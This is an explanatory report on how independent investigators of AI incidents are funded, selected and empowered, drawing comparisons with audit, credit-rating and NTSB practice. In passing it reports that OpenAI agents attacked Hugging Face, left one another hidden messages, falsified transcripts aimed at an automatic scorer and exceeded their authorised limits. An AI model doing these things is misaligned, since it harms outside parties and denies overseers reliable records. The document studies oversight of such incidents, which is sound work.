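METR gets most of its money from donations, including grants from the Packard Foundation and Pew and gifts from people at the trading firm Jane Street. It does not accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR used free computing credits worth about $400,000, less than 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments that Business Standard reports. METR could easily have paid for the credits, so fear of losing them is unlikely to have affected its findings.

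Free use of developers' models is becoming more important. METR relies on it for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so developers support its everyday work. OpenAI's most useful contributions were a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without hacking filters and a tenfold increase in the usage limit, neither of which money could have bought. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to the financial condition, but it is hard to see how anyone who studies unreleased models could fully meet the operational one.

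An evaluator's donors can have a financial stake in the companies it evaluates. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and it has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic named both men as investors when it announced its first big funding round in 2021. If they still hold shares, a damaging report on Anthropic could cost them money. There is no evidence that either has tried to influence METR, but METR's published rule covers donations from companies' employees and doesn't mention investors.

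AEF-1 has the same gap. It is a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Disclosing these stakes would be an easy improvement, though some donors might prefer to give elsewhere.

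Other evaluators charge for their work. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, generally asks for a fair market fee and argues that a mature industry should pay its evaluators. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, and grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it. Fees let an evaluator grow with demand without needing rich patrons. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model".

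The history of bond ratings suggests that a ban on result-dependent fees is not enough. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer.

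Moody's is a good comparison because a change in the economy would have affected both agencies, although this was not a randomised experiment. Even without a bonus for each high rating, an agency had a reason to be generous, because it wanted to rate the issuer's next bond too. Paid AI evaluators have the same reason, and it may be stronger because they have only a handful of possible clients. Losing OpenAI would hurt a security firm such as CrowdStrike less, since it has thousands of customers outside AI. But those customers may one day need help with an embarrassing break-in, so the firm also has a reason to be discreet.

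### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a conflict of interest because the factories they inspected chose and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Of the 473 factories in the study, all of which had to submit yearly audits, they randomly assigned about half to the new system.

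The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff revisited some of the factories soon afterwards to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the researchers measured 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, as one would expect if they chose a safe number instead of measuring. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution. The factories also reduced their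 emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions varied), with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some of the changes would also be easier to copy in AI than others.

| Gujarat | Investigations of AI incidents |
|---|---|
| Factories had to have an audit | Developers can refuse an investigation |
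| Many firms could do the same audit | Only a few organisations can do the work |
| A central fund paid the auditors | Donors pay METR; developers pay some others |
| Staff could repeat a reading at the same chimney | A second team could repeat counts, but may disagree about motives for good reasons |
| The law set a numerical limit | No agreed limit separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour |

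The incentive to please whoever does the choosing is the part of the Gujarat case that applies best to AI evaluators. OpenAI chose METR, as the factories chose their auditors. But many of the Gujarat auditors sold a cheap document that their clients needed for the regulator, whereas METR's staff took up this work because they think AI could be catastrophic. Nothing suggests that METR has fabricated a measurement. If its dependence on developers affects its reports, it is more likely to affect what they emphasise or leave out, which repeating a measurement would not detect.

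### The hope of being invited back

In a footnote to its Hugging Face report, METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. It also admits there that its wish not to deter other companies affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

METR had made a similar acknowledgment in May, in its survey of four developers. It disclosed that its need for good relationships had influenced its choice to offer companies a "silent exit", how hard it resisted redactions, and its decision to leave out some unflattering claims. The omissions are the most worrying, because readers can't adjust for claims they never see.

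The footnote helps readers judge which way METR's wording may be biased. METR had reason to soften its wording and none to exaggerate OpenAI's faults, so its criticisms deserve more weight and its compliments less. For example, METR may sincerely believe that the exercise was an excellent precedent, but saying so also encourages other developers to do the same. This kind of pressure is less likely to have affected the figures for agents and messages, because METR would have had to falsify them. A much better reason to doubt some of those figures is that METR used AI tools to analyse the transcripts.

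However, the line between substance and presentation isn't always clear. Moving a finding from the first page to an appendix can keep people from hearing about it. METR's motive for softening was partly public-spirited, but readers still have to allow for it.

Even when evaluators disclose a conflict of interest, readers probably won't allow for it enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they didn't, and the guessers did not discount their advice enough. METR's investigators were not trying to mislead anyone, so disclosure may not lead them to exaggerate, but their readers could easily fail to discount enough, as the guessers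 did.

Evidence also suggests that METR has not lost access by being candid. In August it questioned how OpenAI had assembled the first set of records, and it later reported that the records were incomplete. OpenAI invited it back both times. In May METR published its view that Anthropic had not supported an important claim in a risk report. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the widest access any evaluator has announced. METR works with several developers, so no single one can shut it down. Developers need credible evaluators and have very few to choose from, and a company that suddenly dropped METR would face awkward questions.

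These cases are only partly reassuring. They show that developers tolerated the criticism METR chose to make, but developers may have picked METR because they expected its criticism to be tolerable. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found a similar problem in developers' access programmes for ordinary researchers. Companies generally select the participants, which makes favouritism more likely, and researchers can be reluctant to investigate certain risks because they fear losing their accounts. A small university group that needs one company's model for its next paper is in a much weaker position than METR.

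Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees are willing to tell them. According to Formosa Deportiva, OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on access to sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could lose a source of information even if their formal access stayed the same.

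### Former colleagues

People move between developers and evaluators in both directions. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she founded METR. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Page Hedley, who leads the evaluator Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Balesni and Korbak moved from evaluators to developers after leading the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, when Balesni worked at Apollo and Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute.

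Evaluators have similar ties to one another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce. Hedley once ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. None of this is improper, and such ties are to be expected in a small field. But two evaluators who agree may have learned their methods, and some of their assumptions, from the same people.

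METR also acknowledges closer connections. It has disclosed that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) and that it worked in a shared research centre that hosted some developers' staff. Its conflict-of-interest rules require it to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose any that remain in its assessments. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. Those rules are a demanding standard for METR, because a company looking for another accountant has many to choose from.

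The case for hiring former insiders is that evaluators need their knowledge. In a forum post, Elizabeth Barnes, METR's chief executive, explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for those developers. Former employees also know where a company is likely to keep an embarrassing record, and which explanations are implausible. They do not always sympathise with their old employer. Barnes says she was one of the most openly critical people at OpenAI.

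Sympathy can also come from shared beliefs. METR's staff and many safety researchers at the developers believe that AI might escape human control, and some of the same foundations fund their field. This could lead METR both to trust a developer's safety team too readily and to overestimate how dangerous an incident was. The two errors would bias a report in different directions, which may be why METR attracts such different critics. Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it, while David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has attacked METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic.

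Hoping for a future job may distort an evaluator's judgement more than having held a past one. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, these analysts rated their future employers more favourably than other agencies did, but they did not inflate their ratings of other companies. Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that the prospect of such a move can also encourage accuracy. Investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate when accuracy offered better career prospects.

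The hope of a job at an AI developer probably attracts talented people to evaluation and makes them careful, but it also gives them a reason to go easy on the company they want to join. According to Bak-Coleman, the employment check in AEF-1 misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the gap on job offers is the most urgent to close.

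### Assigning evaluators

The Gujarat experiment suggests that someone other than the developer should choose the investigator. An outside body could keep a list of qualified evaluators, clear them in advance for confidential work and pick one at random after each serious incident. Even with only four organisations on the list, random selection would prevent a developer from picking the most lenient. Klyman and colleagues propose a milder measure for research access, in which outside reviewers help companies judge applications impartially.

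OpenAI's recent choice of evaluators shows that such a list is possible but would be difficult to run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded evaluations. thezvi considers all four good choices, though he thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Each evaluator has its own subject, so OpenAI decided who would examine what. A random draw could not simply have swapped them, because Goodfire, for example, specialises in analysing the internal workings of models.

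Goodfire also had Anthropic as an investor in 2025. A developer could reasonably object if a lottery gave access to its secrets to a company partly owned by a competitor. AEF-1 only partly addresses this. Bak-Coleman notes that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one. A workable system would let developers object for stated reasons and let the outside body decide. The AI Evaluator Forum could hardly be that body in its present form, because its members would be competing for the assignments.

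Secrecy is another obstacle to assigning evaluators by lottery. Boero reports that Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. A lottery that spread the work more widely would expose each company's secrets to more outsiders. Developers would probably accept assigned investigators for incidents sooner than assigned evaluators for routine evaluations, because incident investigators can often work without details of a model's design.

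### A common fund

A fund that all developers pay into would separate an evaluator's income from its verdict on any one of them. It would make more difference for evaluators that now charge fees than for METR, which already gets its money elsewhere. The fund needn't be large. Paying thirty evaluators, six at each of five developers, the highest salary METR advertises ($503,000) would cost about $15 million a year. METR's recent funding commitments would cover those salaries alone for more than four years.

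The fund's spending rules would matter more than its size. If developers controlled its board, evaluators would have reason to avoid offending the whole industry instead of one company. The fund could pay for a fixed number of assessments in advance, regardless of what earlier ones found, and let someone else choose the evaluators. Brundage similarly suggests letting companies pay evaluators but not select them. None of these measures would give evaluators access that a developer refused to grant.

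### Checking by a second evaluator

Developers and evaluators could adopt repeat checks sooner than any other part of the Gujarat system. For example, a second organisation could classify the motives of the same 100 agents in the Hugging Face attack without seeing METR's answers, and the two could publish how often they disagreed. The transcripts could stay on OpenAI's premises. As in Gujarat, the checks would work best if the first evaluator couldn't predict which findings the second would examine.

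If the second evaluator also read the confidential version of the report, it could catch the softening METR describes in its footnote, which a recount would miss. A university group or a firm with other funders would be a better choice than an organisation with the same donors and advisers. Developers would have to trust more people with their secrets, and the best-qualified checkers may be busy with their own investigations.

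Even others at METR can't easily check the work of the team embedded at Anthropic. According to Boero, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. This protects confidential information, but it prevents some of the colleagues best able to notice a mistake from reviewing the work.

### Fixed terms

A fixed term protects an evaluator's independence only if the developer can't end it early and the evaluator isn't hoping for an extension. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. thezvi quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI may well be deciding whether to renew while Apollo writes its final report. The companies could avoid this by agreeing on the next term before the first results arrive, or by ruling out renewal from the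 start.

Evaluators should not stay at a company so long that they grow too comfortable there. Bak-Coleman sees the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors as a model for embedded evaluators, and the Commission normally moves each inspector to another plant within seven years. AI models change so quickly that a year or two may be a better limit for evaluators.

Evaluators could also restrict job moves. US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year after someone who worked on the company's audit leaves the firm to become one of its top executives. An AI evaluator could forbid its staff to discuss jobs with a developer while they are assessing it, or to take a job there for a year afterwards. Some good researchers would refuse those terms, but salaries of up to half a million dollars should persuade others.

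## What would investigators with legal powers be able to do?

A lottery or a common fund would make evaluators less dependent on developers, but a developer could still refuse them access. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil aircraft crashes in the United States whether or not the manufacturer wants it to. It also investigates serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and ships. Some critics of the Hugging Face investigation want the same for AI.

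### How the NTSB works

The U.S. Code requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aircraft accident. The NTSB may also investigate any other transport accident that it considers catastrophic or that "involves problems of a recurring character". After an aircraft accident, the airline or other operator must notify the NTSB at once. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the operator must also preserve the wreckage, the flight recordings and its internal documents about the accident. The operator may move wreckage only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage.

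The NTSB sets its own scope. It must establish the facts, circumstances and probable cause of an accident, in whatever detail it chooses. Under *49 USC 1134*, its investigators can enter the accident site and inspect any related record, process, control or facility. They can also copy records of any date, take evidence away and question anyone who knows something relevant. The NTSB alone decides how and when to test the evidence.

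If a company ignores a subpoena (a legal order to testify or hand over evidence), the NTSB can sue to enforce it. Under the U.S. Code, a federal court can then punish continued refusal as contempt. The threat of contempt matters far more than the NTSB's own fines, which were capped at $1,850 in 2022.

The NTSB gets much of its technical knowledge from the companies involved. According to its document *The Party System*, the NTSB has about 400 employees and supplements them by designating other organisations as "parties" to an investigation. An aircraft's manufacturer is usually a party but has no right to be one. Party representatives follow the NTSB's instructions and can't be lawyers or represent insurers. They sign an NTSB form stating that no party may withhold relevant information. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the NTSB its findings. Parties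 can propose a probable cause, but the NTSB makes the final determination of cause.

Parties to an NTSB investigation may not publish what they learn before the NTSB does. Boeing broke this rule in June 2024, when an executive gave reporters details of the inquiry into a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The NTSB let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to the investigation's information. Even with a subpoena, investigators cannot obtain records that were never made. In the same case, Boeing's workers had removed and refitted the panel without making the record that company rules required.

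The party system creates its own conflict of interest. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study by the research organisation RAND, warned that parties who expect to be in court over a crash may not assist the investigation impartially. The NTSB accepts this risk because it needs the parties' engineers.

The NTSB's reports are free to read online. It can publish a company's trade secret if a key finding, a safety recommendation or the probable cause depends on it. It must first give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment, but the company can't veto publication. If a report takes more than two years, the NTSB has to explain the delay to Congress.

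Companies get some protection in return. The NTSB does not assign blame, and the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a civil action for damages. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

### The Hugging Face attack under similar rules

| Step | What happened | Under rules like the NTSB's |
|---|---|---|
| Start | OpenAI agreed terms with METR ten days after its security alert | OpenAI notifies the investigator as soon as it suspects its agents |
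| Scope | OpenAI set the dates; the two sides agreed on seven questions | The investigator sets both |
| Records | OpenAI selected the transcripts | The investigator searches OpenAI's systems and keeps copies |
| HPIM | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it | The investigator decides whether and how to run it |
| Staff | Nine researchers talked to METR | The investigator can question anyone, under oath if necessary |
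| OpenAI's own inquiry | OpenAI published its report on the same day as METR's | OpenAI gives its findings to the investigator, who controls when they appear |
| Redactions | OpenAI decided | The investigator decides after hearing OpenAI |

A law copied directly from aviation might not have led to an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. US rules define an aircraft accident by death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and the attack hurt nobody. The clause on recurring problems would be a better model, because OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

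Legal powers would probably have made the biggest difference to the scope of the investigation. An investigator with those powers could have examined the behaviour's origins in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own network, both of which OpenAI excluded from the investigation. The investigator could also have demanded records from other companies, such as the cloud provider whose customer's machine the agents used. In Anthropic's case, an investigator could have subpoenaed the testing company Irregular.

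HPIM would have been evidence, like the wreckage in a crash investigation. OpenAI encrypted the model instead of deleting it, which might well have satisfied a preservation rule, but the investigator rather than OpenAI would then have decided whether to run it again in isolation. Rerunning it could have changed the findings about motive, as Anthropic's reruns of its own models did.

The investigator could also have asked OpenAI's staff under oath about similar incidents. The employees who knew about the German wiki would then have had to mention it by law, and a worried employee would find that easier than choosing to speak to a reporter.

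A subpoena could not have restored the parts of the transcripts that agents lost when their containers reset. AI agents would still have had to do most of the reading, and wider access would have given investigators even more to read.

The public might also have waited longer. METR published 28 days after it agreed terms with OpenAI. The NTSB usually issues a short preliminary report within about a month, but it took more than 17 months to finish its investigation of the 737 panel. OpenAI was rolling out a new flagship model less than two months after the attack, so a report that took 17 months would have described models several generations old. And if OpenAI had been a party to such an investigation, it would have needed permission to publish its own account in August.

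The aviation system's rule for suspected crimes would also need rethinking. The NTSB must give priority to the FBI if the attorney general concludes that an intentional crime may have caused an accident. A person who did what the AI agents did to Hugging Face would have committed crimes, but an AI agent can't be prosecuted, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff intended the attack. An AI law would have to settle who leads in such cases, since witnesses talk less freely when they fear prosecution.

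The other question is how to investigate incidents that cross borders. Under an international convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country of manufacture takes part. AI has no equivalent convention, but a similar rule would have meant a German investigation of the wiki incident with American participation.

### What the law allows now

In December 2026, no law in the EU, California, New York or Illinois creates an investigator like the NTSB. The EU comes closest.

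| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duty after an incident | Power to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Partial: the Commission can demand information and evaluate models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No dedicated investigator |
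| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No dedicated investigator |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual audits begin in 2028 | Report incidents | Audits, but no dedicated investigator |

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model and ask for access to it, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. METR, which already has a small contract with the AI Office, would be an obvious candidate. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

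These powers are for checking whether developers comply with the Act and for investigating risks to the EU as a whole. The Commission could use them after an incident, but the two articles don't let it question employees under oath or seize records. It has had these powers only since 2 August, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

The Act might not cover HPIM at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release HPIM. The Commission could more easily ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model played only a small part in the attack.

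The duty to report applies to serious incidents, which the Act defines as those involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. Stolen passwords and source code do not clearly fall into any of these categories. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed covers such thefts more clearly and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

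California's SB 53 has a narrower definition. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The category closest to the Hugging Face case covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents did falsify their transcripts, but OpenAI could argue that small tests aimed at an automatic scorer didn't raise that risk. The law also exempts deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exemption may not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, but a developer's lawyers would raise it.

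A report under SB 53 goes to California's Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from public records requests. The public gets only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Large developers must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but SB 53 does not require them to use any.

New York's deadline is shorter, and the state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois' audits may be more useful, because an auditor who comes every year could check whether a developer logs and reports incidents properly. But audits are scheduled, and the next one might be months away when an incident occurs.

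Covino and colleagues note that even when an incident is serious enough to trigger the three state laws, the developer has to provide little more than a summary. Officials would learn from it that something happened, but they would still have to rely on the developer to find out why.

### The inquiries of 2026

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC has also asked for marketing materials, plans to seek testimony from top executives, and will send demands to other AI companies later.

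The FTC has the power that METR lacked, but it is investigating whether the companies broke consumer protection law, for example by misleading customers about safety. It can decide that without knowing why HPIM behaved as it did. Companies' answers to FTC demands are normally confidential unless the agency brings a case, so it could learn far more than METR did while telling the public far less. As of early December, it does not appear to have published anything it obtained.

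The FTC's independence is also open to question. According to Engadget, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. Aviation had a similar problem in its early years. From 1926 the US Department of Commerce had to promote flying as well as investigate crashes, and its secretary could decide whether to publish the results. In 1975 Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation.

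Congress has obtained little so far. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, but nothing OpenAI gave him appears to be public.

Democrats could subpoena AI companies from January, when they take control of both chambers of Congress and the committees' subpoena powers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is on the party's oversight agenda. Senator Ed Markey has joked about the large number of subpoenas Congress will issue. A committee can force a company to answer in public, which the FTC rarely does, but its members have few technical staff and a political interest in the answers.

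House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. It will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, so it will depend on voluntary answers, as METR did.

Australia's parliament opened an inquiry into the online portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The parliament's committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, but they would struggle to enforce a summons against a developer's staff in California.

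The White House accord relies on promises instead. Besides the external auditor, its signatories agreed to internal controls and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord doesn't create an investigator, and no court can enforce it. It could still help an investigation if it leads the companies to keep better records. If a company breaks a public promise, the FTC may also have grounds to accuse it of deceiving customers.

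### The case for compulsion, and the objections

The main argument for giving investigators legal powers is that a developer couldn't limit an investigation to the questions it is happy to answer. Investigators could also examine developers that never volunteer. OpenAI and Anthropic have received most of the scrutiny in 2026 partly because they disclosed incidents and gave outsiders access. A company that logs little and invites nobody gets less scrutiny, and a compulsory system would remove that advantage.

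Opponents reply that companies will record and disclose less if investigators can seize whatever they write down. The worry is reasonable, because staff might discuss an incident by phone instead of in writing, or route every document through lawyers to make it privileged. In July, Anthropic searched old transcripts for incidents that nobody else had noticed, and a developer might stop doing this if each discovery led to a subpoena. The NTSB's own rules protect some safety information that companies volunteer, because disclosure might discourage them from providing more.

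A law can limit how much companies cut back on record-keeping. Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders, for example, and an equivalent rule could require AI developers to keep agents' transcripts and network logs for a fixed period. Developers would find it harder to give up these records than to stop writing frank emails, because they need the records to train and debug their models. Aviation also has a confidential channel, run by NASA since 1976, through which pilots can report their own mistakes and often avoid a penalty. A similar channel for AI could encourage reports of near misses.

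The bar on using NTSB reports in lawsuits also helps, but a similar bar for AI incidents could make it harder for victims to sue. Someone whose data an agent stole might have no other account of what happened, since the evidence would be in the developer's systems. Lawmakers could protect the report's conclusions while leaving the underlying records available to courts, which is roughly how US law treats aviation investigations.

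The other objection is that governments lack the expertise. Few people can interpret an agent's chain of thought or trace a behaviour to its training, and METR advertises salaries more than twice what most federal employees can earn. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produced one of the year's most thorough technical investigations. A public body could also hire METR or another evaluator and give it legal access, or use the developer's own engineers without letting them decide the cause, as the NTSB does in its investigations.

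Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, makes the opposite complaint about private evaluators. He argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. METR is indeed too small to investigate every serious incident at every developer, but Gottheimer's bill would not fill that gap. It would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release, which would not have covered HPIM.

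### Proposals for an AI incident board

The most direct proposal is the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell (R-Texas) and Ritchie Torres (D-New York) introduced on 18 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the root causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent more. Like the NTSB, the board could not regulate companies or assign liability.

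The board would differ from the NTSB in two ways. The NTSB has to investigate every civil aircraft accident, whereas this board would investigate only if a majority of its members voted to. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, which would make it harder to ignore an embarrassing one. The board would also be part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which works closely with the companies the board would investigate. The bill contains rules on access to information, but descriptions of it do not mention subpoenas, without which a developer could still decide what the board saw.

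The United States has tried something similar. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, began reviewing major hacks in 2022. It had no subpoena power, but its questions led Microsoft to correct a public explanation of how Chinese hackers had got into officials' email. *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2024) records a hearing on the board's results and unresolved problems. Congress never established the board by statute, and the Trump administration abolished it in January 2025, as ExecutiveGov reported. An administration would find it harder to abolish a statutory board, though it could leave seats empty or cut the board's budget.

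Another bill in the same package, the BRIDGE AI Act, would address the shortage of expertise with a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from companies, universities and national laboratories. Recruits from developers would know where to look for evidence, but the board would need rules to keep them off cases involving their former employers.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security stronger powers. Developers would have to report covered incidents within 15 days, and the department could order them to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), however, it covers only systems offered to third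 parties, and only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Either limit would probably have excluded the attack that prompted the bill.

The exemption for testing is a serious flaw, because most of the best-documented incidents of 2026 began in tests. Lawmakers have a good reason to exempt testing, since developers might test less if they had to report every alarming result. But lawmakers could end the exemption once an agent reaches a real system outside the test environment.

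Covino and colleagues want standard rules for what reports of incidents involving internal models must contain, who receives them and by when. They also suggest that Congress ask each developer how often its agents went beyond their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those cases it disclosed. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out a similar question about a wider pattern. The developers' answers would also help a new board decide how many investigators it needs.

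A federal law could weaken state rules as well as add to them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would originally have stopped states from imposing new obligations on audits and incident reporting. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to expand incident reporting, but that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. All these bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in January.
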